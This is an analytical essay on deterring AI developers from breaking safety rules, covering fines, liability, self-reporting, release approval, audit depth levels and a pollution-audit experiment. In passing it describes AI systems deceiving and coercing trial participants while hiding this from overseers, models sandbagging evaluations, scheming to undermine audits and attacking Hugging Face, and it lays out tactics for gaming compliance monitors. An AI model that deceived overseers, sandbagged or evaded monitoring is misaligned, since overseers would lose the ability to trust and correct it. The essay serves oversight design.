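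Suppose the example developer could pay at most $60 billion, including any insurance. Its expected liability for the added risk is 0.005 × $60 billion = $300 million, although the expected harm is $500 million. The developer would therefore commit a violation worth $400 million to it, even though the expected harm exceeds that gain.

An expected liability of $300 million seems enough to deter a violation worth $200 million to the developer if the victims are certain to win. If they had a 60 percent chance of proving that the skipped safeguard caused the disaster, the expected liability would fall to $180 million and the violation would be profitable.

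The shortfall grows as the harm becomes rarer and larger. In every row below the expected harm is $500 million, and the developer can still pay $60 billion.

| Possible loss | Added chance (percentage points) | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 5 | $500 million |
| $100 billion | 0.5 | $300 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.05 | $30 million |
| $10 trillion | 0.005 | $3 million |

Liability therefore works worst against the largest disasters. A sanction for the violation itself, imposed before any harm, doesn't have this weakness. Waiting for the $100 billion disaster is like relying on an audit that catches one violation in 200, which would require a fine of $100 billion to match the expected harm. If the developer can pay at most $60 billion, a regulator needs a detection probability p of only about 0.8 percent ($500 million divided by $60 billion) for the average penalty per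 violation to match that harm. Even infrequent audits could achieve this rate, which is the same for every row of the table.

Fines imposed before harm occurs are also limited by what the developer can pay. A violation that added one percentage point to the chance of a $10 trillion loss would have an expected harm of $100 billion, more than the developer owns. A fine could still outweigh a $200 million gain, but a developer that expected to dominate the industry might have far more to gain. For such risks, someone has to be able to prevent the violation, or at least stop it in progress.

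The form of liability also changes the result. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if its care fell short of what the court requires. Suppose a safeguard costs $400 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion loss from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Society gains because the expected loss falls by $500 million.

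Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $600 million without the safeguard and $700 million with it ($300 million in damages plus the safeguard's $400 million cost), so it doesn't adopt the safeguard. Under negligence, adopting the safeguard frees the developer from liability, so it spends $400 million to avoid an expected $600 million. This is why Shavell finds the problem less severe under negligence. But negligence requires the court to know what adequate care is, and the field has few settled practices to measure a developer against.

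Shavell also considers requiring companies to buy liability insurance. A company that can't pay the full loss has little reason to buy it voluntarily, because much of the premium covers losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. If insurers can observe how careful companies are, they will charge careless ones more, and compulsory insurance works well. If they can't, it can make companies less careful. A utility with $200 million in assets and a compulsory $1 billion policy might skimp on staff training, since the insurer would pay for an accident. A company insuring AI developers would have the same difficulty unless it could see audit results.

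Another option is to require developers to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that this may undesirably keep out companies with few assets. Some of them could easily pay for the expected harm, though not for the worst case. A $100 billion minimum would limit AI development to a few very large companies. Courts could also hold parent companies liable, which helps when the parent has more money than its subsidiary and enough control to make it careful.

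### Making the worse violation cost more

In 1970 the economist George Stigler pointed out that a thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000. A penalty schedule provides marginal deterrence if it gives someone who will break the rules anyway a reason to choose the lesser violation.

This example covers three violations by the developer: reporting an incident late, skipping a test for a dangerous capability, and running the test but concealing that it found the capability. The figures below are invented, but it seems reasonable to assume that concealment is the most harmful, because the danger is no longer hypothetical, and the hardest to catch. A late report has a date on it, and a skipped test leaves a gap in the records, but a developer that conceals a result may have altered the records an auditor would check.

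| Violation | Expected harm | Sanction probability (p) | Expected penalty under a flat $2 billion fine | Fine equal to h/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late report | $10 million | 0.8 | $1.6 billion | $12.5 million |
| Skipped test | $500 million | 0.25 | $500 million | $2 billion |
| Concealed capability | $2 billion | 0.1 | $200 million | $20 billion |

Under the flat fine, the developer has the most reason to file its reports on time and the least reason to disclose a dangerous capability. Concealing the capability does four times the expected harm of skipping the test, but the fine for concealment must be ten times as large because the developer is also less likely to be sanctioned for it.

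Suppose a developer in a hurry would gain $600 million by skipping the test or $1 billion by concealing the result. Under the flat fine, skipping leaves it $100 million ahead on average and concealing leaves it $800 million ahead, so it conceals. Under the harm-based fines, skipping still leaves it $100 million ahead on average, but concealing leaves it $1 billion behind, so it skips the test, which is bad but much less dangerous than concealing the result.

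Stigler's argument weighs against setting every fine at the maximum, which Becker's condition alone might seem to recommend. But A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell note that marginal deterrence can conflict with deterring violations in the first place. Suppose a statute caps all fines at $2 billion, so that concealment has an expected penalty of at most $200 million. To give skipping the test a lower expected penalty than concealment, the regulator must keep the fine for skipping below $800 million. A developer that gains $200 million by skipping the test would then expect to profit from skipping it.

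Better detection of concealment could resolve the conflict. Protecting and rewarding employees who report it might raise p for concealment from 0.1 to 0.3, which would raise the expected penalty under the same cap to $600 million. The regulator could then fine a developer up to $2 billion for the skipped test, and concealment would still be the more expensive choice, at least for a developer that gains about the same from either.

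### A discount for confessing

A regulator can also charge a lower fine to violators that report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell calculate that a violator that reports itself should pay p × F, the amount it would expect to pay if it kept quiet, or slightly less, with certainty. It then has a reason to report, and breaking the rule is no more attractive than before because the expected cost is about the same.

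A developer that reports the skipped test itself would pay 0.25 × $2 billion = $500 million, a discount of 75 percent. For the concealed capability, it would pay $2 billion, a discount of 90 percent. The discount has to be larger when a violation is harder to detect. When the full fine equals h/p, the payment for a self-reported violation always equals h, the expected harm.

The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to examine companies that have already confessed. Kaplow and Shavell find that the saving grows if examiners make mistakes, since the regulator then needs more examinations for the same deterrence. But processing reports and collecting payments also costs money, and for minor violations this may cost more than it saves. Early reports can also reduce the harm. Kaplow and Shavell mention toxic spills, and a prompt report that someone had stolen a model's weights might similarly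 give potential victims time to prepare.

The discount should shrink as evidence accumulates. If an auditor has already asked for the missing test results, and the chance of a sanction has risen to 90 percent, a developer that confesses should pay $1.8 billion. A fixed discount would encourage developers to wait to confess until an auditor was close to catching them.

Confessing can also cost the developer more than the payment to the regulator. Suppose news of the skipped test would cost it $150 million in lawsuits and lost contracts. Keeping quiet would then cost it 0.25 × $2.15 billion, or about $538 million, on average. The regulator can therefore charge no more than about $388 million for a confession, or the developer will keep quiet.

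Companies may stay silent even when the discount for reporting is well designed. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that some underestimate the chance of punishment, while others know that detection is especially unlikely in their case. A company may also not know that it has done anything wrong, as OpenAI said was true of it until Hugging Face told it about the attack. Many real discounts are also too small. Audits would be necessary even if discounts worked well, because if the regulator stopped checking developers that reported nothing, p would fall to zero and nobody would pay anything to confess.

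### Stop orders, release approval and personal liability

Once a fine has reached its ceiling, the regulator needs another way to change what the developer does. One option is a stop order, such as the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill. An order covering all the example developer's products would cost it about $3.3 billion in revenue a month. An order against one model would cost much less, but it would still end the danger from that model if the developer obeyed. Stop orders also work on a developer that has no money or misjudges its chances of getting caught. Their main weakness is that somebody must notice the problem in time.

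Under release approval, the developer can't release a model until a regulator or an authorized auditor agrees. The developer has to produce the evidence, so a missing test result delays the release without an auditor having to discover the gap. Shavell sees safety rules that a company must meet before it starts an activity as a direct answer to the judgment-proof problem, but he notes that the rules are only as good as the regulator's ability to write them, and that a company that meets them pays nothing for the remaining risk.

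Personal liability punishes the people who made the decision, whereas shareholders bear a company's fine and the executive who approved the violation may keep a bonus. Shavell notes that the threat of prison can influence people when the threat of losing their assets is too weak, although prison is costly for society. In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, the threat of prison for failing to report makes self-reporting work better, and nobody goes to prison because every violator reports. But in real companies, responsibility for a release may be spread over dozens of people, and careful managers might refuse a job that could land them in prison for a colleague's mistake. Penalizing anyone who knowingly signs a false safety statement would at least make clear who is responsible.

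The benefits of release approval have to outweigh the costs of reviewing every model, including the safe ones. Suppose one proposed release in 20 has a hidden flaw with an expected harm of $500 million, and the review catches 60 percent of these flaws. Each review then prevents 0.05 × 0.6 × $500 million = $15 million of expected harm. If a review costs $5 million, and the month it takes costs the public and the developer $50 million in lost benefits, the policy does more harm than good.

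If the review also wrongly delays one safe release in 20, at a cost of $300 million each, the average cost rises by about $14 million, to $69 million. Approval is then worthwhile only if the expected harm from a flawed release exceeds about $2.3 billion. If the flaw adds half a percentage point of risk, the possible loss would have to exceed roughly $460 billion. The calculation leaves out developers that would build safer models because they expected a review, so the true threshold may be lower. It still suggests limiting approval to models that could contribute to the worst disasters.

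One objection to letting an agency block releases is that it could use that power to favor established companies or demand concessions unrelated to safety. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies do, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. He blames strict regulation for almost entirely stifling nuclear energy in the United States. He also doubts that any rules short of a global ban on models above some level of capability could guarantee safety, because nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe.

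Approval at release also comes too late to prevent harm during internal use, such as the attack on Hugging Face. To stop a similar attack, a regulator would need checks before training or internal deployment, which would give it even more power over the company's daily work.

### Weil's damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would rely mainly on tort law, the part of civil law that lets injured people sue for compensation. He accepts that ordinary compensation can't deter the worst disasters, because the award would bankrupt the company or the courts might no longer be functioning. He would therefore make the company pay for the catastrophic risk when it causes a smaller harm.

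In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces participants and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion on average. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant receives an additional $20 million in punitive damages. A large company can pay $2 billion, unlike the cost of the catastrophe, which nobody could pay.

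The $2 billion figure assumes that every such deployment ends in a successful lawsuit. If only one in four did, the developer would expect to pay $500 million for a $2 billion risk. Under the h/p formula, the award would have to be $8 billion, or $80 million for each participant.

Weil acknowledges serious legal obstacles. Punitive damages traditionally require malice or recklessness, which victims could rarely prove in AI cases. Courts are also reluctant to award many times the ordinary damages, and the ratio in his example is 200 to 1. He argues that state courts have the power to change these doctrines and that legislatures could do it sooner. With legislation, developers would know the rules before any case arose, which matters because the expectation of liability changes their decisions.

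Weil was replying to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. By Weil's account, they see tort law mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives, partly because it develops slowly and can't adequately handle very large harms. They also worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil replies that it would hold back innovation only where the risks exceed the benefits, and that governments can subsidize useful research directly. He prefers strict liability because it rewards developers for finding new safety measures, while a negligence rule rewards them only for using established ones. But Shavell found that negligence gives a company with limited assets a stronger reason to take known precautions than strict liability does.

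A more troubling objection is that the scheme depends on near misses. If a system's first serious failure is the catastrophe, no earlier victim can sue. Developers could also prevent the small failures without reducing the large danger, for example by keeping a deceptive system out of clinical trials while using it elsewhere. Weil acknowledges this problem and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. That would keep courts from awarding punitive damages for unrelated accidents, but there would still be no lawsuit if a developer had prevented all the small failures.

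In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) goes further and calls tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects. He points out that society depends heavily on developers to discover and understand the risks. A developer that expects its internal research to become evidence in court may well do less of it, or write less down. He wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to have the power to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs.

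Weil does include one check before harm occurs, a requirement that developers carry liability insurance. The required coverage would rise with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough money to insure itself could not deploy the system. Weil calls this a hybrid between liability and regulation, and in practice it would be a form of release approval by an insurance company. He was still advocating the whole package in February 2026, according to a talk notice from Harvard College (2026).

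A harm-based fine has a practical advantage over Weil's scheme because it doesn't need a victim. If an auditor finds that a developer skipped a safeguard, the regulator can fine the developer for the risk at once, even if nobody was hurt. But an auditor can find only what someone thought to look for, whereas a victim can sue over a failure that no rule anticipated. Tort law therefore seems more useful as an addition to audits than as a replacement for them.

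### When the probability of harm is disputed

The $2 billion fine in the worked example assumes an added risk of half a percentage point, which nobody can measure directly. Suppose three experts put the added risk at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percentage point. With a $100 billion loss and a p of 0.25, they would recommend fines of $40 million, $400 million and $4 billion.

A regulator that trusted the experts equally could average their estimates to get 0.37 percentage points. That gives a fine of about $1.5 billion, nearly all of it due to the highest estimate. Using the middle estimate would give a fine of $400 million, half the amount needed to cancel the developer's $200 million gain. The average is the right choice for calculating expected harm, but it gives a lot of influence to any expert willing to name an extreme number.

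Often the regulator only has to settle whether the added risk exceeds a threshold. The developer gains $200 million, so the violation is a net loss to society if it raises the chance of a $100 billion loss by more than 0.2 percentage points. A regulator convinced that the increase is larger than that can set the fine just over g/p, without deciding whether the increase is 0.5 or 1 percentage points.

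Weil points out that every policy to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate of the danger, even if nobody writes it down. He thinks a jury is better placed than a regulator to make that estimate because it decides after a particular system has failed. The failure is evidence of the danger, but people who have just watched a system fail may overestimate how close it came to something worse. A legislature could avoid case-by-case arguments about probability by fixing penalties in advance for broad types of violation, such as skipping a test for biological risks. Developers would know what to expect, but the categories would need regular revision as the models changed.

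Uncertainty about the harm is also a reason to put more effort into detection. A fine set ten times too high could cost a developer billions, while an unnecessary audit costs about $3 million. An audit deep enough to test the safeguard itself might also show which expert's estimate was closest.

A short stop order can serve the same purpose. Suppose a one-month delay costs $50 million and allows tests that would settle the question, and the regulator considers each of the three experts equally likely to be right. If the highest estimate is correct, the tests would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, so on average the delay prevents at least $333 million. The order should name the tests that would end it and expire on a fixed date, because the experts may still disagree after seeing the results.

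## AI Assurance Levels: a proposal for how deep an audit should go

The worked examples assumed a 30 percent chance that one audit catches a violation lasting all year. The real chance depends on what the developer lets the auditor see, and for how long. Brundage and colleagues sort audits by depth into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Outsiders can rely more on the auditor's conclusion at a higher level, but the developer isn't necessarily safer, since the auditor could conclude with great confidence that its safeguards are poor.

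At levels 1 and 2, the auditor looks mainly for mistakes and negligence and assumes the developer isn't actively lying. At levels 3 and 4, the auditor also looks for lies. The cost figures in the table are the proposal's own loose estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | What the auditor can see | Deception the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; an organization chart; signed statements from management | Any deliberate concealment, including undisclosed models and training runs |
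| 2 (moderate) | Several months or more; $1 million or more | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training logs; records of computer use, safety decisions and past incidents; staff in several departments | Long-running concealment, hidden systems, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, including its weights; training data; internal messages about safety; any process or employee | Tampering with the monitoring tools, collusion between several parties, compromised hardware |
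| 4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs across the computing infrastructure and inspections of facilities at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

### What each level would find

Suppose a developer promises to test every model for dangerous hacking skills before its own staff use it, but secretly runs one untested model internally.

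A level-1 auditor sends prompts to the system under audit, runs private tests for dangerous capabilities, and spends a short time trying to break the safeguards. The auditor also reads the documents the developer provides and interviews a few key employees. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A level-1 auditor has no way to learn whether the developer has a separate, secret model.

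A level-2 auditor relies mostly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests to confirm that they were real, checks whether a model is deliberately performing badly, and compares statistical signatures to confirm that customers are getting the audited model. The auditor could then conclude that the developer followed its release rule for a particular model. This work would expose cherry-picked test results or a written policy that nobody follows. It would reveal the secret model only if that model appeared in the sampled records, and a careful developer could probably keep it out.

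At level 3, everything the company does is in scope. The auditor compares the company's total computing power with its declared uses, so a large undisclosed training run would show up as a gap. If there is no gap, the auditor could conclude that there were no undisclosed runs above an agreed size. A secret model would probably come to light unless it was small or the developer had tampered with the monitoring. Someone other than the developer has to pay for the audit.

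Level 4 borrows from how arms control treaties are verified. Specialized hardware confirms what each computer has been running, several audit teams work independently, and employees can earn a bounty for reporting hidden computing power. The conclusions should hold even against a rich and determined cheater. Brundage and colleagues think this level may eventually be needed to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

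### Why the authors start with levels 1 and 2

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest that a developer could count as "most advanced" if, in the past year, it produced a system within three months of the best at the time.

Level 1 matches the best current practice, so developers could adopt it immediately. The proposal cites an early example in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. But a level-1 auditor depends heavily on the developer's word, which is a weak basis for trusting the companies likely to build dangerous systems first. Level 2 reduces that dependence. As of January 2026, it seemed achievable by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to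 protect secrets.

The proposal doesn't claim that level 2 is enough. It leaves open which systems will eventually need the higher levels, because it describes level 3 as very difficult today and level 4 as infeasible. Its recommendation therefore reflects what auditors can do now more than what the risks may require.

The main obstacle to levels 3 and 4 is that an auditor can't rule out deception without knowing that nothing important is missing. Even very small actions can matter. An employee could carry a model's weights out of a data center on a USB stick, or disable a safety feature with a minor edit. Researchers are working on "proof of training", which would let an auditor confirm how a developer used its computing power and thus limit the size of any hidden model. Whistleblower bounties need no new technology, but they work only if someone who knows about the deception comes forward.

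Secrecy is another obstacle, because the evidence that would convince an outsider is often what the developer most needs to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, let a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but they still take too much computation to be practical at scale.

Conclusions at these levels also have to stay true after the main audit is finished. One option is to place auditors permanently inside the company, as American regulators do at nuclear plants and the largest financial institutions. Another is a data diode, a device that can send a small, agreed amount of information out of a data center but cannot carry commands back in.

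With large investments starting soon, Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. They also warned that AI systems might one day scheme to undermine an audit. In January 2026, they estimated that auditors had "at least a few months" before models could do this in a very sophisticated way.

### Why auditors look beyond the released model

A good audit result for one model is weak evidence about the rest of the company, because developers run many systems at once. These include experimental models like those that attacked Hugging Face, previews for partners, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product.

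An AI system's behavior can also change without any retraining. A developer might relax a filter, connect the model to a new tool, or send some users to a different model. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still help cause harm once other software lets it take a long series of actions. Conversely, strong controls around a dangerous model may keep the risk low, which a test of the model alone wouldn't reveal.

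A company might protect its public product well but leave its stored weights exposed to theft. A thief could then run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen.

Outside testing can also miss dangers in the model it covers. The worst behavior testers find is only a lower bound, since more time or skill might reveal something worse. A model may also perform badly on purpose, or do well because the developer trained it on the test questions. Testers can therefore show that a danger exists much more easily than that it doesn't.

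For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Records of hardware use may point to a system the developer didn't mention. Interviews can reveal who has the power to approve a release after a failed test, and whether staff feel able to object.

### Depth and deterrence

Repeating an audit doesn't help if the method can't detect the violation. Deeper access can improve the method, which matters most when the developer hides what it has done.

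Suppose the example developer skips its safeguard, gains $200 million, and alters the records it shows auditors. A level-1 auditor cannot detect deliberate concealment. As invented figures, assume a level-2 audit would catch the concealment 20 percent of the time, because some cover-ups are clumsy, and a year of level-3 auditing would catch it 70 percent of the time. As before, half of all findings lead to a sanction, and repeated audits succeed or fail independently.

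| Audits in a year | Chance of detection | Sanction probability (p) | Break-even fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve at level 1 | 0 | 0 | No fine is large enough |
| One at level 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | $2 billion |
| Four at level 2 | 0.59 | 0.30 | $678 million |
| One year at level 3 | 0.70 | 0.35 | $571 million |

Twelve shallow audits do not deter this developer and may even encourage it to alter its records, because they make it riskier to break the rule openly but no riskier to hide the violation. Four level-2 audits deter almost as well as a year at level 3, but they would cost at least $4 million, take several months each, and probably miss some of the same violations.

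Repeated shallow audits still make sense for violations that developers don't hide, such as filing a report late. A regulator with a limited budget could combine frequent shallow audits with an occasional deep one. Developers would then have to worry that the next deep audit would uncover what they had hidden from the shallow ones.

### Continuous monitoring and how firms may adapt

Because AI systems change quickly, Brundage and colleagues would time each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release, a training run or an incident would trigger a separate review. Software would monitor the things that change fastest, such as the public product's responses, and alert the auditors to any changes.

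A certificate would list the conditions it depends on, including the model version and safety settings. If one of them changed significantly, the certificate would be downgraded automatically until someone had reviewed the change. But nobody has agreed on how big a change has to be to count as significant. Auditors would be overwhelmed by trivial updates if the threshold were too low, and could miss a dangerous change if it were too high.

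Monitoring also gives a company more opportunities to shape what the auditor sees. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a single compliance figure in each of twelve rounds. An auditor checks some of the rounds and flags a report if its distance from the true figure exceeds

1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

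where p̂ is the reported figure, as a share between 0 and 1, and n is the number of cases behind it. This is the usual margin for sampling error at 95 percent confidence.

In one strategy, the company exaggerated by five percentage points, but only in rounds that it knew the auditor would skip. None of the five audit policies in the study caught it. When the auditor instead chose four rounds at random and kept them secret, the company could exaggerate in every round or guess which rounds the auditor would skip. The auditor caught both approaches in all 30 runs of the simulation.

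Keeping audit dates secret doesn't help against a company that weakens its evidence by reporting on fewer cases. If a report covers 1,000 cases and the figure is near 50 percent, the margin of error is about 3.1 percentage points, so the auditor flags a five-point exaggeration. If the report covers only 100 cases, the margin grows to 9.8 points and the same exaggeration passes, even if the auditor checks every round. A developer could do something similar by using only a small set of conversations to measure its safety filter's failure rate. Requiring at least 500 cases exposed this strategy at the first check, but the rule would also flag an honest company that had few cases to report.

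Burnat and Davidson also tested an auditor who checks every remaining round after seeing a gap of more than four points. Against a company that always exaggerated, this rule halved the unaudited exaggeration compared with checks every third round. But a company that knew the initial audit dates and behaved well on them never triggered the extra checks.

The simulation uses invented data and companies that follow fixed scripts, so we can't use it to estimate how often real firms would try any of this. The simulated auditor also excuses some false reports because they rest on few cases, even though it has the true figure. A real auditor with that figure would be unlikely to do so. The results are most useful as a warning to the people who design the monitoring.

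### Public and private auditors

Deep audits give auditors access to a company's most sensitive information, which raises the question of whether those auditors should work for the government. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one in the European Union. It finds that public bodies do more of the auditing where the possible harm to outsiders is large, the risks are uncertain, the information is secret, and verification is expensive. They also tend to do more in markets with only a few companies.

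The researchers scored each industry from 1 to 3 on these and related factors. Cybersecurity at nuclear plants averaged 2.66 and aviation 2.43, and public bodies are heavily involved in auditing both. Telecommunications equipment and company accounts each averaged 1.43. Private auditors do most of the auditing in both, and in telecommunications the government mainly checks the auditors. Part of the reason is that there are too many new radio devices for any agency to test. Frontier AI has few developers, so an agency could more easily keep up with them.

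Stein and colleagues use this pattern to derive three steps for assigning an audit. A government should first ask how critical the audit is, then ask who has or could build the necessary staff, skills and access, and then choose the auditor who fits. For AI, they recommend that public bodies or their appointed experts carry out tests that require access to a model's inner workings or involve threats to national security. Private firms under public oversight could handle governance audits, most security audits and standard tests of a model's answers.

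The comparison offers limited support for that advice. It shows who audits in each industry but doesn't measure how well they do it, and nine cases can't establish what caused the pattern. Some measurements are also crude. For example, the researchers judged the uncertainty of an industry's risks partly by the length of its technical standards, and public concern by the number of news search results.

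Brundage and colleagues prefer a mostly private system. They doubt that governments can hire enough experts and keep pace with the technology, and they worry about concentrating power over AI in one institution. A government that wrote the rules, inspected the companies and imposed the penalties would have few checks on its own mistakes. They still want public authorities to set minimum standards for auditors and punish negligent ones. Licensing private verification organizations (IVOs) follows the same general idea.

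Both proposals combine private auditors with public supervision, and they differ mainly over who should run the most sensitive tests. Even there they overlap, because Brundage and colleagues expect level 4 to need government involvement, partly for access to national security information. It seems sensible for a public body to test whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons, because it can already hold the relevant secrets, and for private firms to do the more routine work.

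### What internal audit can add

A developer's internal auditors know its products, work there all year, and don't have to negotiate for access. They can preserve logs and catch problems between outside audits. Stein and colleagues say that in nuclear cybersecurity, company staff help collect the evidence and public bodies judge it. Internal auditors at AI developers could likewise prepare evidence for outsiders to sample and test.

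Because internal auditors answer to the company, Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit alone insufficient to give outsiders credible assurance. Boeing's experience supports their view. The company certified most of the 737 MAX itself, and in its internal surveys, 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

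### Objections to deeper audits

The largest developers can easily afford an audit. The example developer earns about $4.6 million an hour, roughly the annual cost of a level-3 audit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a start-up might abandon a product rather than pay for even a level-1 audit. They respond that companies should face deeper audits only where the risks justify them, and that automation should reduce some of the costs. They also want all frontier developers to take part, because voluntary audits put the companies that pay for them at a disadvantage.

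Developers may object that auditors could leak their trade secrets, especially if the same firm also audits a rival. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors and potential buyers. Auditors could work on the AI developer's premises, use monitored computers, and divide the most sensitive material among different people. If a developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors do. These methods are probably adequate for levels 1 and 2. Technology that lets an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets has so far worked only on small models outside commercial use.

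The shortage of auditors may be harder to fix. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. Stein and colleagues think a public body alone would need hundreds of auditing staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU. Brundage and colleagues propose training academics, accrediting auditors, and building teams from several organizations under one lead auditor. They believe this could supply enough people for broad coverage at the lower levels, but not for level 3 or 4 audits everywhere.

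Many of the available experts own shares in AI companies. The authors would bar them from leading an audit of a company whose shares they hold directly, but would let them contribute specialized work if they disclosed the holding. A small audit firm might turn down the riskiest clients because it couldn't afford a lawsuit from one of them. To prevent this, the authors suggest limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practices.

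Finally, auditors have no generally accepted set of detailed criteria to apply. Rigid criteria could turn audits into box-ticking and fall out of date within months, while loose ones would let companies shop for a lenient auditor. Under the proposal, the goals of an audit would stay fixed while the methods could change, and an oversight body would inspect the auditors' work. Auditors would also judge companies against the law and the industry's best practices, since a company judged only against its own promises could pass by promising very little.

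## The Gujarat pollution audits: who pays and who checks the auditor

An auditor with full access to a company's records can still leave a violation out of the report. Many auditors have an incentive to do so, because the company they audit chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomized experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested whether removing this incentive would make auditors more honest.

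### A market in clean reports

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid an audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator.

The court foresaw the conflict of interest and added safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

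These safeguards failed. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. A proper audit of a textile factory, with samples and laboratory tests, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. At such prices, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Factory owners went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them.

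### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 factories subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so a factory could no longer choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report said. This was nearly twice what the other factories said they paid, but most of the difference covered the cost of doing the audit work.

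Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the readings. These back-checks measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but got no advance warning. The colleges weren't allowed to audit these factories themselves, so they had no auditing work to win or lose from them.

In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

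### The effect on the reports

Under the old system, in which factories hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7 percent of readings for airborne particles were over the legal limit. The back-checks found that 59 percent were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-check readings. Auditors seem to have made up numbers that would pass without attracting attention. They even did this for some very clean factories, presumably because inventing a number was cheaper than measuring.

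Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant. The new rules cut this share by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones, which suggests that licensing auditors for skill and character wouldn't be enough to keep them honest.

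False reporting can cancel out the benefit of frequent audits. Under the old system, about 44 percent of readings broke the limit according to the back-checks, and auditors passed roughly two-thirds of these. If the example developer's auditor also leaves out two-thirds of the violations it finds, one audit a year gives a sanction probability of 0.05 instead of 0.15, and the break-even fine rises from $1.33 billion to $4 billion. If the auditor would cover up the same violations every time, even monthly audits would need a fine of about $1.2 billion, only slightly less than the $1.33 billion needed with one audit a year by an honest auditor.

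### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came largely from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

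Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, which gave those factories the most to fear from an honest report. The estimate also depends partly on a few very high readings in the comparison group. Capping them shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers think the readings are genuine because the factories that produced them had long records of violations.

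The regulator was willing to act when it had evidence. In the year before the experiment, it cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories. Honest audits would probably have changed much less if the regulator had rarely punished anyone.

Because the four changes came as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Two comparisons that weren't randomized give some clues. Reported pollution jumped at factories under the new rules just as accuracy pay began, and in the comparison group, audit firms reported more accurately if one of their factories had recently had a back-check.

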